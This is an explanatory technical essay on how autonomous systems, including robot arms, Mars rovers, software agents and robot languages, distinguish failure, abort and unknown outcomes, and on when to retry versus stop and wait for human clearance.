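# Failure and abort in autonomous action: when a system should retry and when it should stop

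## Success, failure and abort as outcomes of an attempt

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step. Planetary rovers, assembly robots, infusion pumps and software agents are all autonomous to some degree. When an action fails, the system needs a rule for whether to try again, try something else, or stop and wait. A careful design bases that rule on two tests. The first checks whether the result was good enough, and if it was not, the system can normally try again. The second checks whether it is safe to continue or repeat the action. If it is not safe, the attempt ends, and the system may not start another until something outside the retry loop, often a person, has cleared it to do so.

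In an invented example, a robot arm lines up a plug with a socket and pushes it in. The push succeeds if the plug gets within 0.5 mm of full depth within 8 seconds. A sensor in the wrist measures force throughout. If the sideways force exceeds what the socket can bear, the controller stops the push, because pushing harder on a misaligned plug can bend the contacts or crack the housing.

Roboticists use similar success conditions in the laboratory. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a study of how robots can learn from rewards, the arm must fully insert a plug within 190 steps, and a human operator judges whether it succeeded. Another task is to press a memory module into its slot, and the study's definition of success does not require the retaining clips to engage. *PACE* (2026), on insertion guided by touch, also requires a mechanically stable final state, so a connector that goes in and then comes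 loose does not count.

### The four outcomes

An *attempt* is one execution of an action, from its start to a reported outcome. For the arm, it runs from the first movement towards the socket until the controller reports how the push ended. A single attempt can include some fumbling. In the USB task of *PACE*, a small error in position or angle makes the plug hit the rim, and the robot has to search around the opening before the plug will enter. If the arm did this within its 8 seconds, it would still be on its first attempt.

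*Success* means that the attempt met its success condition. The 0.5 mm and the 8 seconds are *tolerance thresholds*, the largest deviations from the target that still count as success.

A *failure* is an attempt that ended without meeting its success condition while the system stayed in a known, safe state. Suppose the plug lands on the rim, the force stays low and the 8 seconds run out. The arm's position is known and nothing has broken, so the arm can back off and push again. A system can retry after a failure, but it doesn't have to. If the plug reaches full depth after 9 seconds, the attempt is still a failure because it missed the time limit, but there is no reason to pull the plug out and start over.

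An *abort* is the ending of an attempt because the system, or a person watching it, judges that continuing or repeating the action is unsafe. The measured or predicted state that triggers it is the *abort condition*, here the excessive sideways force. After an abort, the controller does not retry by itself, but a technician may inspect the socket, find it sound, straighten the plug in the gripper and let the arm push again.

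Sometimes the system cannot tell what happened, and it should then report the outcome as *unknown*. In *Contact Harness* (2026), an agent built on a vision-language model directed a robot through 150 connector insertions, 14 of which failed. Three of the failures involved Micro USB plugs, which are much smaller than the robot's fingertip. The image was too blurry for the agent to judge whether the plug was resting on the correct surface or had jammed, and the gripper's fingers could block the other cameras' view of it. A plug on the correct surface needs more pushing and a jammed one needs less, so either guess could lead to the wrong action.

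A mistaken verdict is harder to catch than an unknown outcome because it doesn't prompt anyone to check. In *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation* (2025), a study of peg insertion with automatic recovery, the software occasionally classified a task as successful when the peg was not fully in. The system also checked the peg's alignment before each insertion, but vision errors sometimes let a slightly misaligned peg pass. The robot then pushed until it reached the compression limit of its wrist, and repeated this until it had used all ten permitted trials. *FORGE* (2024), which trained an insertion policy in simulation together with a predictor of its own success, reports a correct prediction in 27 of 29 real executions of a snap-fit task. That is a good result, but a test that allows only yes or no will give a definite, wrong answer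 in some cases that should be recorded as unknown.

In software, the outcome of an attempt is unknown whenever a reply goes missing. ROS, an open-source software framework for robots, splits an action between a client that requests it and a server that carries it out. In the first version of ROS, *GoalStatus* includes a status called LOST, which only the client can assign and the server should never send. Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) warn in their design article for ROS 2 actions that without a guaranteed response to the request, a robot could execute an action without the client being aware of it.

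Database programmers have argued over what to do in this position. The thread quoted in *How to handle failed COMMIT* (Johnston and Nøvik, 2022) concerns a program that asks a database to make its changes permanent and never receives confirmation. Johnston first advised operating as if the request had failed. Nøvik objected that the program has to treat the state as unknown, and Johnston agreed, since the data might have been saved. Microsoft's *Handling transaction commit failures* describes a way to check. The program writes a marker row at the beginning of each transaction and, if the connection drops during the commit, looks for that row afterwards. If the row is there, the commit succeeded and the program continues; if not, it retries. The arm's equivalent would be to photograph the socket or tug gently at the plug. Until it has done so, it has no good reason either to push again or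 to move on to the next socket.

### Two questions with separate answers

These outcomes depend on whether the result was good enough and whether it is safe to continue or repeat the attempt. These are separate questions because every combination of answers can occur, as the plug and socket example shows. An abort therefore can't be treated as a very bad failure on a single scale.

| | Safe to continue or repeat | Unsafe to continue or repeat |
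|---|---|---|
| **Result good enough** | The plug sits 0.2 mm from full depth after 5 seconds, with low force throughout. The arm moves on. | The plug sits 0.2 mm from full depth after 5 seconds, but the sideways force passed its limit just before it snapped in. The arm stops. |
| **Result not good enough** | The plug rests on the rim when the 8 seconds run out, with low force. The arm may try again. | The plug wedges 3 mm short and the sideways force passes its limit. The arm stops and does not retry. |

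A single scale cannot represent the case in the top right cell, where the attempt meets its success condition but the arm should still stop. The plug is in, so a controller that checked only its depth would report success and go on to the next socket. But the socket may have cracked, and whatever tilted the plug, perhaps a bent gripper finger, will probably tilt the next one too. When the two answers conflict like this, the safety answer must determine the next move, and the record should keep both.

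The bottom left cell is the everyday case, and requiring someone to clear a stop here would waste their time. *FORGE* describes a snap-fit task in which harmless failures were useful. The experimenters began with a force threshold of 7.5 newtons and raised it by 5 newtons at each execution until the policy predicted success. The part should not have snapped in below 15 newtons. Nine of the ten runs succeeded at the third execution, at 17.5 newtons, and the other succeeded at the second. Each early failure showed the experimenters that the part needed more force. Raising the threshold makes sense when the required force is unknown. But a limit based on what the socket can bear must not rise because an attempt failed, or the arm will keep pushing harder until something breaks.

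Experimenters often count aborts as failures. *PACE* automatically stops a trial when the force at the wrist is excessive and records it as a failure, along with trials in which the robot made no contact or ran out of time. This does no harm when the goal is to compare policies, but a controller that received only the word "failure" could not distinguish a robot that had missed from one that had pressed too hard.

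Separate answers can come from the same sensor. The Ethernet plug in the same study has an elastic latch and needs sustained pressure to go in, so a rise in force can mean either normal progress or harmful jamming. Both tests use this reading, and the designer has to work out what it means for each.

### Other meanings of "abort"

The meaning of "abort" in several widely used kinds of software differs from its meaning for the arm. They use the word for events after which a retry is routine, so an engineer who relies on the word alone can choose the opposite of the correct response.

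The database sense of "abort" is the oldest of those discussed here. A transaction is a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all, such as the two halves of a bank transfer. In *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), a transaction either commits, and its effects last, or aborts, and none of them survive. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, works the same way. Its documentation page *ABORT* describes a command that rolls back the current transaction and discards its updates. The command is identical to the standard ROLLBACK and is kept for historical reasons.

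Because an aborted transaction leaves no changes in the database, running it again is usually safe and sometimes expected. When transactions running at the same time would produce an inconsistent result, PostgreSQL makes one of them fail with a "serialization failure". Its documentation page *Serialization Failure Handling* recommends retrying these errors unconditionally, as long as the program repeats the complete transaction, including the logic that chose the values to write. It advises more care with some other errors, such as a clash between two supposedly unique keys, which may recur on every try.

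Gray also noted that this convenience has a limit, because some actions, which he called "real," cannot be undone. His examples involve cash dispensers and airplane wings. A database holds real actions back until the transaction commits. If the transaction aborts, the data are as they were before it began, so the database can safely retry. The robot arm cannot wait to push until the push is certain to work, and it cannot safely retry because an aborted push leaves the plug wherever it stopped, possibly wedged at an angle.

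In gRPC, a framework through which one program calls functions in another over a network, ABORTED is one of a fixed set of status codes. gRPC's *Status Codes* sets out when a service should return it and when it should choose one of two neighbours:

- UNAVAILABLE, if the client can retry just the failing call;
- ABORTED, if the client should retry at a higher level;
- FAILED_PRECONDITION, if the client should not retry until somebody has explicitly fixed the state of the system.

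"A higher level" means a longer sequence of steps that contains the failed one. Say a client reads a value, calculates a new one, and asks the service to write it only if the old value has not changed. If another client has changed it, the write fails. Sending the same write again would not help, because the calculation used an outdated value, so the client has to start again from the read. Google's guidance on retries likewise recommends repeating the whole transaction rather than the individual request. For another database, YDB's *gRPC status codes* lists ABORTED as retryable with an "instant" backoff (the wait before the next try) and FAILED_PRECONDITION as non-retryable.

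The arm's abort is therefore closest to FAILED_PRECONDITION. The match is imperfect because that code is for operations the service refuses to begin, not for danger as such. But a programmer who put the arm behind a gRPC interface and matched the terms by name would return ABORTED, telling every client to start over after a dangerous sideways force.

ROS uses the word in yet another way. In ROS 2, *GoalStatus* defines ABORTED as a goal that the server terminated without an external request, and CANCELED as one that ended because a client asked. The two statuses show who ended the action, but not whether there was any danger or whether to retry. *Understanding actions*, a ROS tutorial for beginners, has the reader steer a simulated turtle and press a second key before the first rotation has finished. The server then replaces the first rotation with the new one and logs "Aborting previous goal",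 although nothing has gone wrong. ROS 1 had a narrower definition, under which the server aborted a goal "due to some failure", but that wording also leaves open whether the failure was harmless.

This ambiguity causes trouble in practice. *Handling task failures in a fleet adapter for robots using an API*, a question posted by osama-z-salah on the Open Robotics forum, describes a robot that sometimes fails while docking at its charging station. A fleet adapter is the software that connects a robot to a system managing many of them. In the demonstration code that osama-z-salah had followed, the check for whether a command had finished could return only true or false. The real robot's interface can also return "abort", and the branch of the program that should handle it contains the comment "no idea". osama-z-salah asks how to make the adapter restart the failed phase whenever an abort occurs,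 or report that the whole task has failed and send the robot back to its parking place.

Either response could be right. If "abort" means that the robot missed the dock and is standing on clear floor, the event is a failure as defined above, and restarting the phase is reasonable. If it means that the robot drove into something, restarting would drive it into the same thing again, and parking it may be no safer. Both cases return the same status, so code that acts on the status alone can't be correct for both. Before filling in that branch, osama-z-salah would need to learn from the robot's maker which events produce an "abort", or get the interface to return a reason with the status.

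## Why designers keep the two conditions apart

NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed in January 2004 and drove for hours at a time without supervision. A radio round trip took about 20 minutes on average, and the operators usually sent one set of commands per Martian day, or *sol*. As Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues explain in *Surface Navigation and Mobility Intelligence on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, the rovers therefore had to detect trouble and stop on their own. The operators found out afterwards and needed to know whether a drive had merely fallen short or had put the rover at risk.

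*The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* (Biesiadecki and Maimone, 2006) lists twenty faults that could end a drive, ten *goal errors* and ten *motion errors*. A goal error meant the vehicle was still safe but had missed its objective. A motion error meant the vehicle had already entered an unexpected state, and the driving software then blocked all further motion until people on Earth had analysed the problem. The two classes correspond closely, though not exactly, to failure and abort.

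The table groups the faults by what went wrong. Visual odometry, which appears in the table, measures how far a rover has actually moved by comparing images from before and after a short drive.

| | Goal error | Motion error |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | A command to reach a waypoint times out. The time-of-day limit arrives during a command. | A single driving step within a waypoint command times out. |
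| **Terrain and tilt** | The navigation software finds no safe path. The rover makes too little progress, goes back and forth, or is stuck. | The tilt is excessive or unknown. The suspension angle is excessive or unknown. The rover leans too little to the north. |
| **Sensors and data** | Visual odometry fails too many times. A steering calibration uses a bad angle sensor. | The camera software reports an error. The position software reports an error, probably from the inertial sensor. The drive tables are corrupt. |
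| **Motors and arm** | None | A motor reports an error. A contact switch stops the motion. The arm is out of its stowed position during a drive. |
| **Commands and scheduling** | A stop or shutdown command arrives. Another activity needs a shared resource. The activity manager does not permit driving. A drive is already running. | None |

Several of the goal errors come from scheduling. For example, the operators set a time of day by which the rover had to stop driving so that it could take pictures and send them to Earth. A rover that reaches this limit halfway to its target needs only more time.

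The motion errors mostly come from hardware faults or readings outside their limits. The entry about leaning north concerns power, because both rovers worked south of the Martian equator with fixed solar panels and collected less sunlight when they leaned the wrong way. Leaning the wrong way doesn't immediately damage a rover, but a rover short of power may be unable to drive to a better slope.

A timeout can fall in either class, probably because long and short commands overrun for different reasons. A waypoint command contains many steps and perhaps a detour around rocks, so an overrun may only mean that the route was long. A single step is one short arc or turn, so if it takes too long, something is probably wrong with the wheels or the ground under them.

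Even this distinction is hard to maintain. In *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, Rankin, Maimone and colleagues describe the same two classes on Curiosity, a later rover. They discuss command timeouts under goal errors, but also write that an overrun stops the drive with a motion error. Both labels can apply because a drive that stops partway has also missed its target, so a motion error on Curiosity always sets a goal error too. The purpose of the limit matters more than the label. On Curiosity, a time limit is a safety check as well as a schedule, because it can keep a turn on the spot from continuing while the wheels dig themselves in.

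Finding no safe path counts as a goal error, although it resembles an abort because the software ends the drive when every route it has examined looks dangerous. The rover's classes depend on the state it is already in, and it has not moved onto any of those routes.

Spirit ran into both kinds of stop on consecutive sols. Leger, Trebi-Ollennu and colleagues report in *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations* that on sol 155 the rover's tilt passed 22 degrees as it climbed over a hummock, so the tilt check ended the drive. The operators raised the limit for the next drive. On sol 156 Spirit covered 40 metres and then could not reach a waypoint on a slope. The wheels slipped, the rover could not turn tightly enough to correct its heading, and it slid further downhill as it repeatedly reversed direction. Leger and colleagues judged that the rover had been safe throughout because they had planned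 a path that stayed clear of obstacles. Missing the same waypoint above a field of rocks could have been dangerous.

Opportunity's worst drive shows that falling short of a goal can be the first sign of danger. On sol 446 the operators commanded 50 metres of driving across sandy ripples, but the rover advanced only 2 metres and was then stuck for more than a month. Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone explain in *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (2007) that, in the driving mode it was using, the rover could estimate its position only by counting wheel turns, and the wheels kept turning even though it was barely advancing. Afterwards the operators used visual odometry to check for slip, and never commanded more than 5 metres without confirming that the rover was moving. On sol 603 the new check measured 44% slip on a similar dune and stopped the drive,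 and Opportunity backed out easily on its next drive.

### Curiosity's record, and how its errors clear

Between August 2012 and August 2019, Curiosity attempted 738 drives and completed 622. Fault protection prevented or cut short the other 116. General system protection accounted for 53 of these and mobility protection for 63. Rankin and colleagues calculate that the rover still covered 91.7% of the distance it attempted.

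The count of 116 overstates how troubled the driving was. In 26 cases the operators had expected the drive to run out of time, often because they had told the rover to find its own way and go as far as it could before the limit. The 91.7% figure understates the trouble, because it measures distance and leaves out the days the rover spent waiting for someone to clear a fault.

Visual odometry is a clearer example of harmless failure. The software attempted 20,682 measurements during drives and failed 94 times, usually because the cameras were pointed at bare sand with too few features to track. Only five drives stopped as a result. The operators could choose how many failures to allow on each drive. On sol 2434 they expected many because the ground was almost featureless, so they set the limit at ten. The eleventh failure raised a goal error and ended the drive 2.82 metres short. The operators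 allowed that many because they expected little slip and saw no hazards near the path, so an occasional missing measurement could not put the rover in much danger, but the same limit would have been reckless beside a cliff.

Once Curiosity's software has raised either a goal error or a motion error, later driving commands end without moving the rover until something clears the error. This makes sense for a list of commands that people wrote in advance. They wrote the second command for the spot where the first was supposed to leave the rover, and the same turn from anywhere else could lead onto a rock.

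After a goal error alone, the rover is safe and the team can plan a new route from where it stands. After a motion error, the team must assess what happened and correct it before the rover drives again. The software clears a time-of-day error automatically, so the rover can still turn to a good heading for sending its data to Earth. The team must clear most other faults. Rankin and colleagues report that 81% of fault states cleared within a sol or two. The longest took 12 sols, while engineers looked for the cause of an anomaly in one of the rover's computers.

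Sol 151 was an exception. The tilt limit for that drive was 6.9 degrees, far below the usual 30, and the operators had predicted that the rover might reach it. When it did, both errors cleared automatically and the rover went on to unstow its arm. A stop that someone has foreseen and understood needs less investigation than an unexpected one, even if both come from the same check.

### Failure and abort in agent theory

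Researchers on software agents arrived at a similar pair of terms in a different way. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) studies programs with a "belief-desire-intention" design, which store beliefs about the world, a set of tasks, and a library of plans for carrying out those tasks. A task may have several alternative plans, and a plan may contain subtasks with plans of their own.

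In their account, failure means that the agent could not do something. The need to do it remains, so trying again is reasonable. When a subtask fails, the plan that contains it fails, and the task above it may then try another plan. The task itself has to fail only when no alternatives are left.

An abort means that a task is no longer needed, whether or not the system could have completed it. The abort also applies to the task's subtasks, since they are no longer needed either.

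Their example is an assistant program that helps an employee, Alice, submit a paper to a conference. The program obtains a paper number from her company and follows her progress on the abstract. It then does two things in parallel: it follows her progress on the paper, and it asks her manager for clearance to publish. While Alice is still writing, she learns that she cannot attend the conference, and she tells the program to abort the whole task. The program proceeds in this order:

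1. It aborts the subtasks that are still active. It simply stops following the paper, which needs no clean-up. It also stops waiting for the manager's answer and sends a message cancelling the request.
2. When no subtask is active any longer, it runs the clean-up for the main plan, which tells the company's registry that the paper number is obsolete.
3. The plan reports a failure to the task above it. Since Alice has aborted that task as well, the program tries no other plan and drops the task.

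The program has to deal with the subtasks before it drops the main plan. If it dropped the main plan at once, it would also drop the subtasks' clean-up, and the manager would go on considering a request for a paper that nobody was going to submit. The program cannot unsend the request the way a database rolls back a transaction, so it cleans up by taking a further action that makes up for the request.

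The third step depends on what Alice aborts. If she had aborted only the plan, perhaps because she knew a better way to submit the paper, the task would have remained and the program could have chosen another plan.

A failure in one place can also cause an abort in another. Suppose that Alice finds a fatal flaw in her results, and the task of following the paper fails. That failure travels up to the submission, which needs both parallel branches, so the program sends an abort down the other branch to stop the request for clearance.

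Thangarajah and colleagues use "abort" for work that is no longer wanted. A safety stop ends work because it has become unsafe, though people usually still want it done. If a customer cancels an order while the robot arm is holding a plug over the socket, the arm can put the plug back in its tray, and that is an abort in their sense. If the sideways force passes its limit instead, the arm is no longer allowed to continue, even though the circuit board still needs its connector, as it would after a failure.

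A safety stop usually starts with a low-level sensor reading and has to reach both the motors and every higher-level plan that might repeat the action. If it were reported as an ordinary failure, the system would look for an alternative plan and might find one that pushes the same wedged plug from a slightly different angle.

Clean-up is another difference. Thangarajah and colleagues assume that clean-up procedures never fail, which they acknowledge is a practical simplification. The assumption does little harm when clean-up means sending messages to a manager and a registry. But after a safety stop, the clean-up may itself be a dangerous movement, since pulling out a wedged plug can bend the contacts as easily as pushing it in.

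### Five reasons for two tests

The rovers' faults and the agent's tasks suggest five reasons to test success and safety separately. They concern the state the attempt leaves behind, the evidence each test needs, the consequences of a wrong answer, the best response to doubt, and the authority to resume.

A retry relies on the next attempt starting from much the same state as the last. This is usually true after a failure, such as a plug resting harmlessly on the rim, but it may be false after an abort. On sol 454 Spirit stopped when its software detected more than 90% slip. Biesiadecki and colleagues report that its pictures showed the wheels had dug in by nearly their own radius and several rocks were about to fall into them. A rock inside a wheel had stalled a drive motor before. Driving forward again would have started from a worse position than the first attempt, so the operators backed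 the rover away to find another route.

Curiosity's operators repeated a drive after the rover stopped on sol 2086 at 64.8% slip. They raised the limit for a single reading to 90% and ordered another forward drive on the next sol, which ended at 98.7% slip with no forward progress. The rover escaped on sol 2089 by backing up a metre and taking a different path. Spirit's operators had also raised a limit after sol 155, but they had a larger margin, because their rover had stopped at a tilt of 22 degrees and was stable up to 45. Both teams examined the stop before they changed the limit, whereas a retry loop that loosened its own limits would have done so without that information.

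The tests also need different evidence. A success test can be slow and can wait until the end of an attempt. Visual odometry on Curiosity takes an average of 47 seconds per measurement, which is fast enough to measure how far the rover has gone but too slow to detect that it is starting to tip. Mobility protection therefore checks the rover's state, including its tilt and suspension angles, eight times a second, and separate limits apply to the motor currents.

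Curiosity measures tilt in two ways. It tracks its position with gyroscopes, which give smooth readings but can build up error over time. It guards against tipping with accelerometers, which are noisier but measure tilt directly. A designer who used only one test would lose one of these advantages.

Missing a real danger can do much more harm than wrongly reporting a failure. If the success test wrongly reports a failure, the arm wastes a few seconds on another push, or a rover stops a little short and drives on later. If the safety test misses a real danger, the arm may crack a socket, or a rover may be lost because nobody on Mars can pull it free. Needless safety stops do harm too. When Spirit's operators first tried stopping the rover for lack of progress, they set the slip limit at 40%. They found this too sensitive and raised the limit so that the rover would stop only when it was hardly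 moving. Even a designer who preferred a single calculation of expected loss would have to enter the harm from each kind of error separately.

This difference in consequences also affects what a system should do when it has no answer. The rovers' fault table lists an *unknown* tilt as a motion error, just like an excessive one, so the rover stops if it can't tell whether its tilt is safe. When visual odometry gives no answer, the rover usually carries on with a rougher estimate of its position until the failures exceed the number that the operators have allowed. The arm could follow the same pattern. If its depth sensor gives no reading, the controller can hold still and measure again. If the force sensor gives no reading during a push, the controller should stop pushing, because it can no longer detect that the socket is about to break. A single test with a single default would either halt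 the arm for every blurred measurement or let it push without a working force sensor.

The last reason is that the two conditions differ in who should decide whether to resume. After an ordinary failure, the controller can often decide for itself, because its sensors show where everything is and its program covers the case. It is poorly equipped to decide after an abort, because something has happened that its model of the situation did not predict, and it would have to use the same model to decide whether to continue.

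That does not always mean waiting for a person. In April 2004 a software update allowed Opportunity to stop a drive when the angle of its suspension showed that a wheel was dropping into a hole. This was a motion error, but the operators could write a recovery in advance, in which the rover would back up several metres and then continue in a slower mode that used its cameras to detect and avoid holes. The operators had therefore approved one response to one cause beforehand, and that response did not repeat the failed drive. They could do this only because the software made the reason for each stop available to later commands.

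## Writing failure and abort conditions into an action's definition

Opportunity's operators could prepare a recovery in advance because the rover's software recorded why each drive had stopped. The designer of an autonomous action has to make this possible before the action first runs, by writing down what counts as success, what counts as danger and what should happen in each case. If the definition leaves something out, another programmer has to guess it, or the software uses a default.

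A complete definition has eight fields. The table fills them in for the robot arm, and all of its numbers are invented.

| Field | Question it answers | Plug and socket |
|---|---|---|
| **Precondition** | What must be true before the attempt starts? | The gripper holds a plug, the socket is empty, the force sensor works, and no earlier stop is still in force. |
| **Success condition** | What result is good enough? | The plug is within 0.5 mm of full depth. |
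| **Deadline** | How long may the attempt take? | 8 seconds from the first movement. |
| **Invariant** | What must stay true throughout? | The gripper keeps hold of the plug, and the clamp keeps hold of the circuit board. |
| **Abort condition** | What makes it unsafe to continue or repeat? | The sideways force exceeds 20 newtons, or the force sensor stops giving readings. |
| **Retry limit** | How many attempts may fail before someone else takes over? | Three. |
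| **Response to each outcome** | What happens next? | Success: go to the next socket. Failure: back off, realign and push again, or call a technician after the third failure. Abort: stop pushing and call a technician. Unknown: hold still and measure again. |
| **Clearing authority** | Who may permit another attempt after an abort? | A technician who has inspected the socket. |

The three attempts and the 20 newtons are placeholders, because choosing real values requires evidence about the arm's faults and how much force a socket can withstand.

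If the precondition is false, the action never starts, so it shouldn't count as one of the three attempts. For example, when an arm checks its gripper and finds no plug, the result gives no information about the socket.

A broken invariant and an abort condition both end the current attempt, but an abort condition also rules out the next one. If the gripper drops the plug onto the bench, the push cannot succeed, and the controller should end it at once instead of waiting for the 8 seconds to run out. This counts as a failure because fetching another plug is harmless. Excessive force is an abort condition, so it ends the push and prevents another. A designer who writes only a list of invariants still has to specify which of them permit another attempt when broken.

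A broken condition does not by itself determine the right response. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a robot that must drive down an aisle to a loading area, on the assumption that a nearby obstacle will stay where it is. If the obstacle moves into the aisle, the software ends the drive early. An earlier method would have had the robot wait until the obstacle left and then resume. The paper's method drops that assumption and creates a new skill that takes the robot along a walkway instead.

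Both responses are reasonable, and both keep the rule that the robot must never share a region with an obstacle. Meng and Kress-Gazit's software loosens its description of the world to match what it has observed but leaves the safety rule unchanged. This would be hard to guarantee if a definition mixed the description with the rule.

### Setting a tolerance against measurement error

The success condition concerns the plug's real position, but the controller has only a sensor reading. If the sensor's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, about two-thirds of the readings will be within 0.1 mm of the real position.

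Let *d* be the true distance between the plug and full depth, *u* the standard deviation of the error, and *A* the largest reading that the controller accepts. The chance that the plug passes is

P(pass) = Φ((*A* − *d*) / *u*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed error is no more than *z* standard deviations above its average.

If the controller accepts readings up to 0.5 mm, a plug at 0.4 mm should pass. The controller wrongly fails it when the reading is more than 0.1 mm (one standard deviation) too high, which happens about 16% of the time because Φ(1) is 0.84. A plug at 0.6 mm should fail, but it passes when the reading is at least 0.1 mm too low, which also happens about 16% of the time.

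These error rates apply only near the limit. A plug 0.2 mm short wrongly fails about once in 740 measurements, and a plug wedged 3 mm short is 25 standard deviations away from passing. So the sensor is good enough if nearly every push leaves the plug either almost fully seated or far short, but it is a poor choice if many plugs stop around half a millimetre short.

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, defines a *measurement capability index* for comparing a sensor with a tolerance. The index is the full width of the tolerance divided by four standard deviations. The arm's tolerance of 0.5 mm on either side of the target is 1 mm wide, and its sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, so its index is 1 / (4 × 0.1), or 2.5. In the guide's example of checking a measuring instrument, the index has to be at least 3. The arm would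 reach 3 with a sensor whose standard deviation was about 0.083 mm, or with a tolerance of 0.6 mm on either side. The arm does not have to meet that rule, because a connector is not a measuring instrument, but the result suggests that its sensor is slightly coarse for the job.

The designer can also accept only readings that are comfortably inside the tolerance. Metrologists call the strip between the two limits a *guard band*. It reduces one kind of error and increases the other:

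| Largest reading accepted | Plug at 0.4 mm wrongly fails | Plug at 0.6 mm wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm (no guard band) | 16% | 16% |
| 0.4 mm | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.3 mm | 84% | 0.1% |

The bottom row uses a guard band of two standard deviations, which OIML says is the default in ISO 14253-1, an international standard for inspecting manufactured parts. The guide describes the benefit in terms of the reading, which is all an inspector has. For any reading that the controller accepts, the chance that the plug is really out of tolerance is at most 2.3%, reached when the reading is exactly 0.3 mm. With no guard band, the controller would be wrong half the time on a reading exactly at the limit, whichever way it decided.

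Whether the guard band is worth having depends on the consequences of each error. A wrong pass may send out a loose connector that comes apart inside someone's machine, while a wrong failure usually leads to one more push. But if good plugs often settle at 0.4 mm, the strict limit will reject most of the plugs that do. Each would have about a 60% chance of failing all three attempts, assuming that it stayed where it was and the measurement errors were independent. The arm would then press three times on a plug that was already in and call a technician.

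Retries also weaken the success test, because each one gives the controller another chance to mistake a failure for a success. Suppose a plug is stuck at 0.6 mm and the controller accepts readings up to 0.5 mm. If each attempt ends with a new measurement that has a 16% chance of wrongly falling within the limit, the chance of accepting the plug at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.84³, or about 40%.

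Better measurement reduces both errors at once. If the controller averages four independent readings, the standard deviation halves to 0.05 mm. Without a guard band, the plugs at 0.4 and 0.6 mm get the wrong verdict only 2.3% of the time. Averaging takes longer, and it doesn't help if the sensor is off by the same amount every time. OIML's calculations assume that someone has already corrected for known errors of that kind.

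### Conditions in PROSKILL and PLEXIL

Some robot languages let programmers write most of these conditions into an action's definition. *Proskill* (Ingrand, 2024) presents a language for robot skills and uses it to define a drone's take-off. Before the take-off starts, the drone must be on the ground and not already moving, with a good battery and a valid estimate of its position. During the take-off, the skill must keep control of the drone's motion, and the battery must not become critical. The action should take between 1 and 3 seconds, and the software raises an error if it takes more or less. The lower bound is useful because a take-off reported as finished after a tenth of a second probably didn't happen.

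The definition names one successful ending, "at altitude", and two failures. "Grounded" means that the drone is still on the ground, and "emergency" means that it is in the air but unsafe. When the skill ends, it returns one of these statuses:

- *success*;
- *failure*;
- *failed_inv*, for a broken invariant;
- *interrupted*, if another part of the program stopped it;
- *no_status*, if a precondition was false and the take-off never began.

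A program that calls the skill can therefore distinguish a take-off that did not work from one that stopped because the battery was critical. But "grounded" and "emergency" both have the status *failure*, although only "grounded" leaves the drone in a safe state. To tell them apart, the program must check the skill's result as well as its status.

The preconditions give some protection against a careless retry, because the take-off cannot start again if the drone is in the air or its battery is no longer good. This protection depends on the program having correct information about the drone, and the skill does not supply all of it. Ingrand explains that the software checks the expected state after each ending but does not enforce it. The take-off definition also has no retry limit or clearing authority, so the programmer has to build both into the code that calls it.

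Writing the conditions out separately also lets Ingrand's software translate the definition into a formal model. A checking program can then explore every ending the definition allows before anyone flies the drone.

In PLEXIL (2021), a plan language that NASA projects have used, the programmer can give each step a precondition, a postcondition, an invariant and several other conditions. For the arm, the 0.5 mm would go in the postcondition and the force limit in the invariant. If either is false when PLEXIL tests it, the outcome is "Failure", and a separate *failure type* field records which condition was responsible. A program that reads both fields can tell a missed socket from excessive force.

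PLEXIL ends a step when the step's invariant becomes false, but an invariant can also be unknown. If the force sensor stops giving readings, the invariant "force below 20 newtons" becomes unknown rather than false, and the arm goes on pushing. To make the arm stop, as its definition requires, the programmer has to write that the reading must be known *and* below 20 newtons.

### Retries, responses and defaults

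PLEXIL has no dedicated retry limit, but the programmer can write one as a *repeat condition*, such as "Count < 10", a sample from the language's reference manual (PLEXIL, 2023). A condition like this would be dangerous by itself on the arm, because a step that fails by violating its own invariant can still repeat if its repeat condition is true. The force would probably drop once the arm stopped pushing, and the arm could then push the wedged plug again if the count was still below the limit. The repeat condition therefore has to check why the last attempt ended as well as how many attempts there have been.

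ESL, a robot language from the 1990s, has separate RETRY and ABORT forms, so the programmer has to decide which one each situation calls for. The programmer still has to work out which conditions make a retry safe. ESL allows one retry by default, for a total of two attempts.

AWS Systems Manager, a service for automating maintenance on cloud computers, runs procedures called runbooks, which its users write. By default, it attempts each step only once. AWS's *Error handling with the visual design experience* explains that an error in any step stops the whole runbook, because the setting for failed steps defaults to "Abort". The runbook's author can instead let it continue or send it to a different step, and can choose a separate response for when a user cancels a step. The author can also set a timeout and allow more attempts.

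These settings apply to every error alike. If the author allows three attempts, a step that keeps failing runs three times, whether the cause is a dropped network message or a reference to a machine that does not exist. As in ROS, "Abort" does not imply danger, so the author must decide separately whether someone should investigate before running the runbook again.

Warehouse and factory robots have a more detailed scheme. In April 2026, the German automotive industry association released version 3.0 of VDA 5050, an interface that lets one control system direct mobile robots from different manufacturers (VDA, 2026). Each action in an order has a true-or-false field called *retriable*. If the field is true and the action fails, the robot can mark the action RETRIABLE and wait. The control system can then order a retry or give up on the action, or an operator can fix the problem by hand, in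 which case the action counts as finished. An action has no field for a retry limit, so the control system has to count the retries.

VDA describes the robot's condition separately, using four error levels:

| Level | Can it continue its order? | Can it take a new order? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Yes | Yes | A laser scanner is dirty. |
| **Urgent** | Yes | Yes, but the problem needs immediate attention | The battery is low. |
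| **Critical** | No | Yes | The robot tries to pick up an object that isn't there. |
| **Fatal** | No | No, and a user must intervene | The robot no longer knows where it is. |

The critical level is useful because it covers a robot that cannot finish its current task but can still do other work. The arm is in much the same situation after three harmless failures at one socket, since it could move on to another board while a technician looks at the first.

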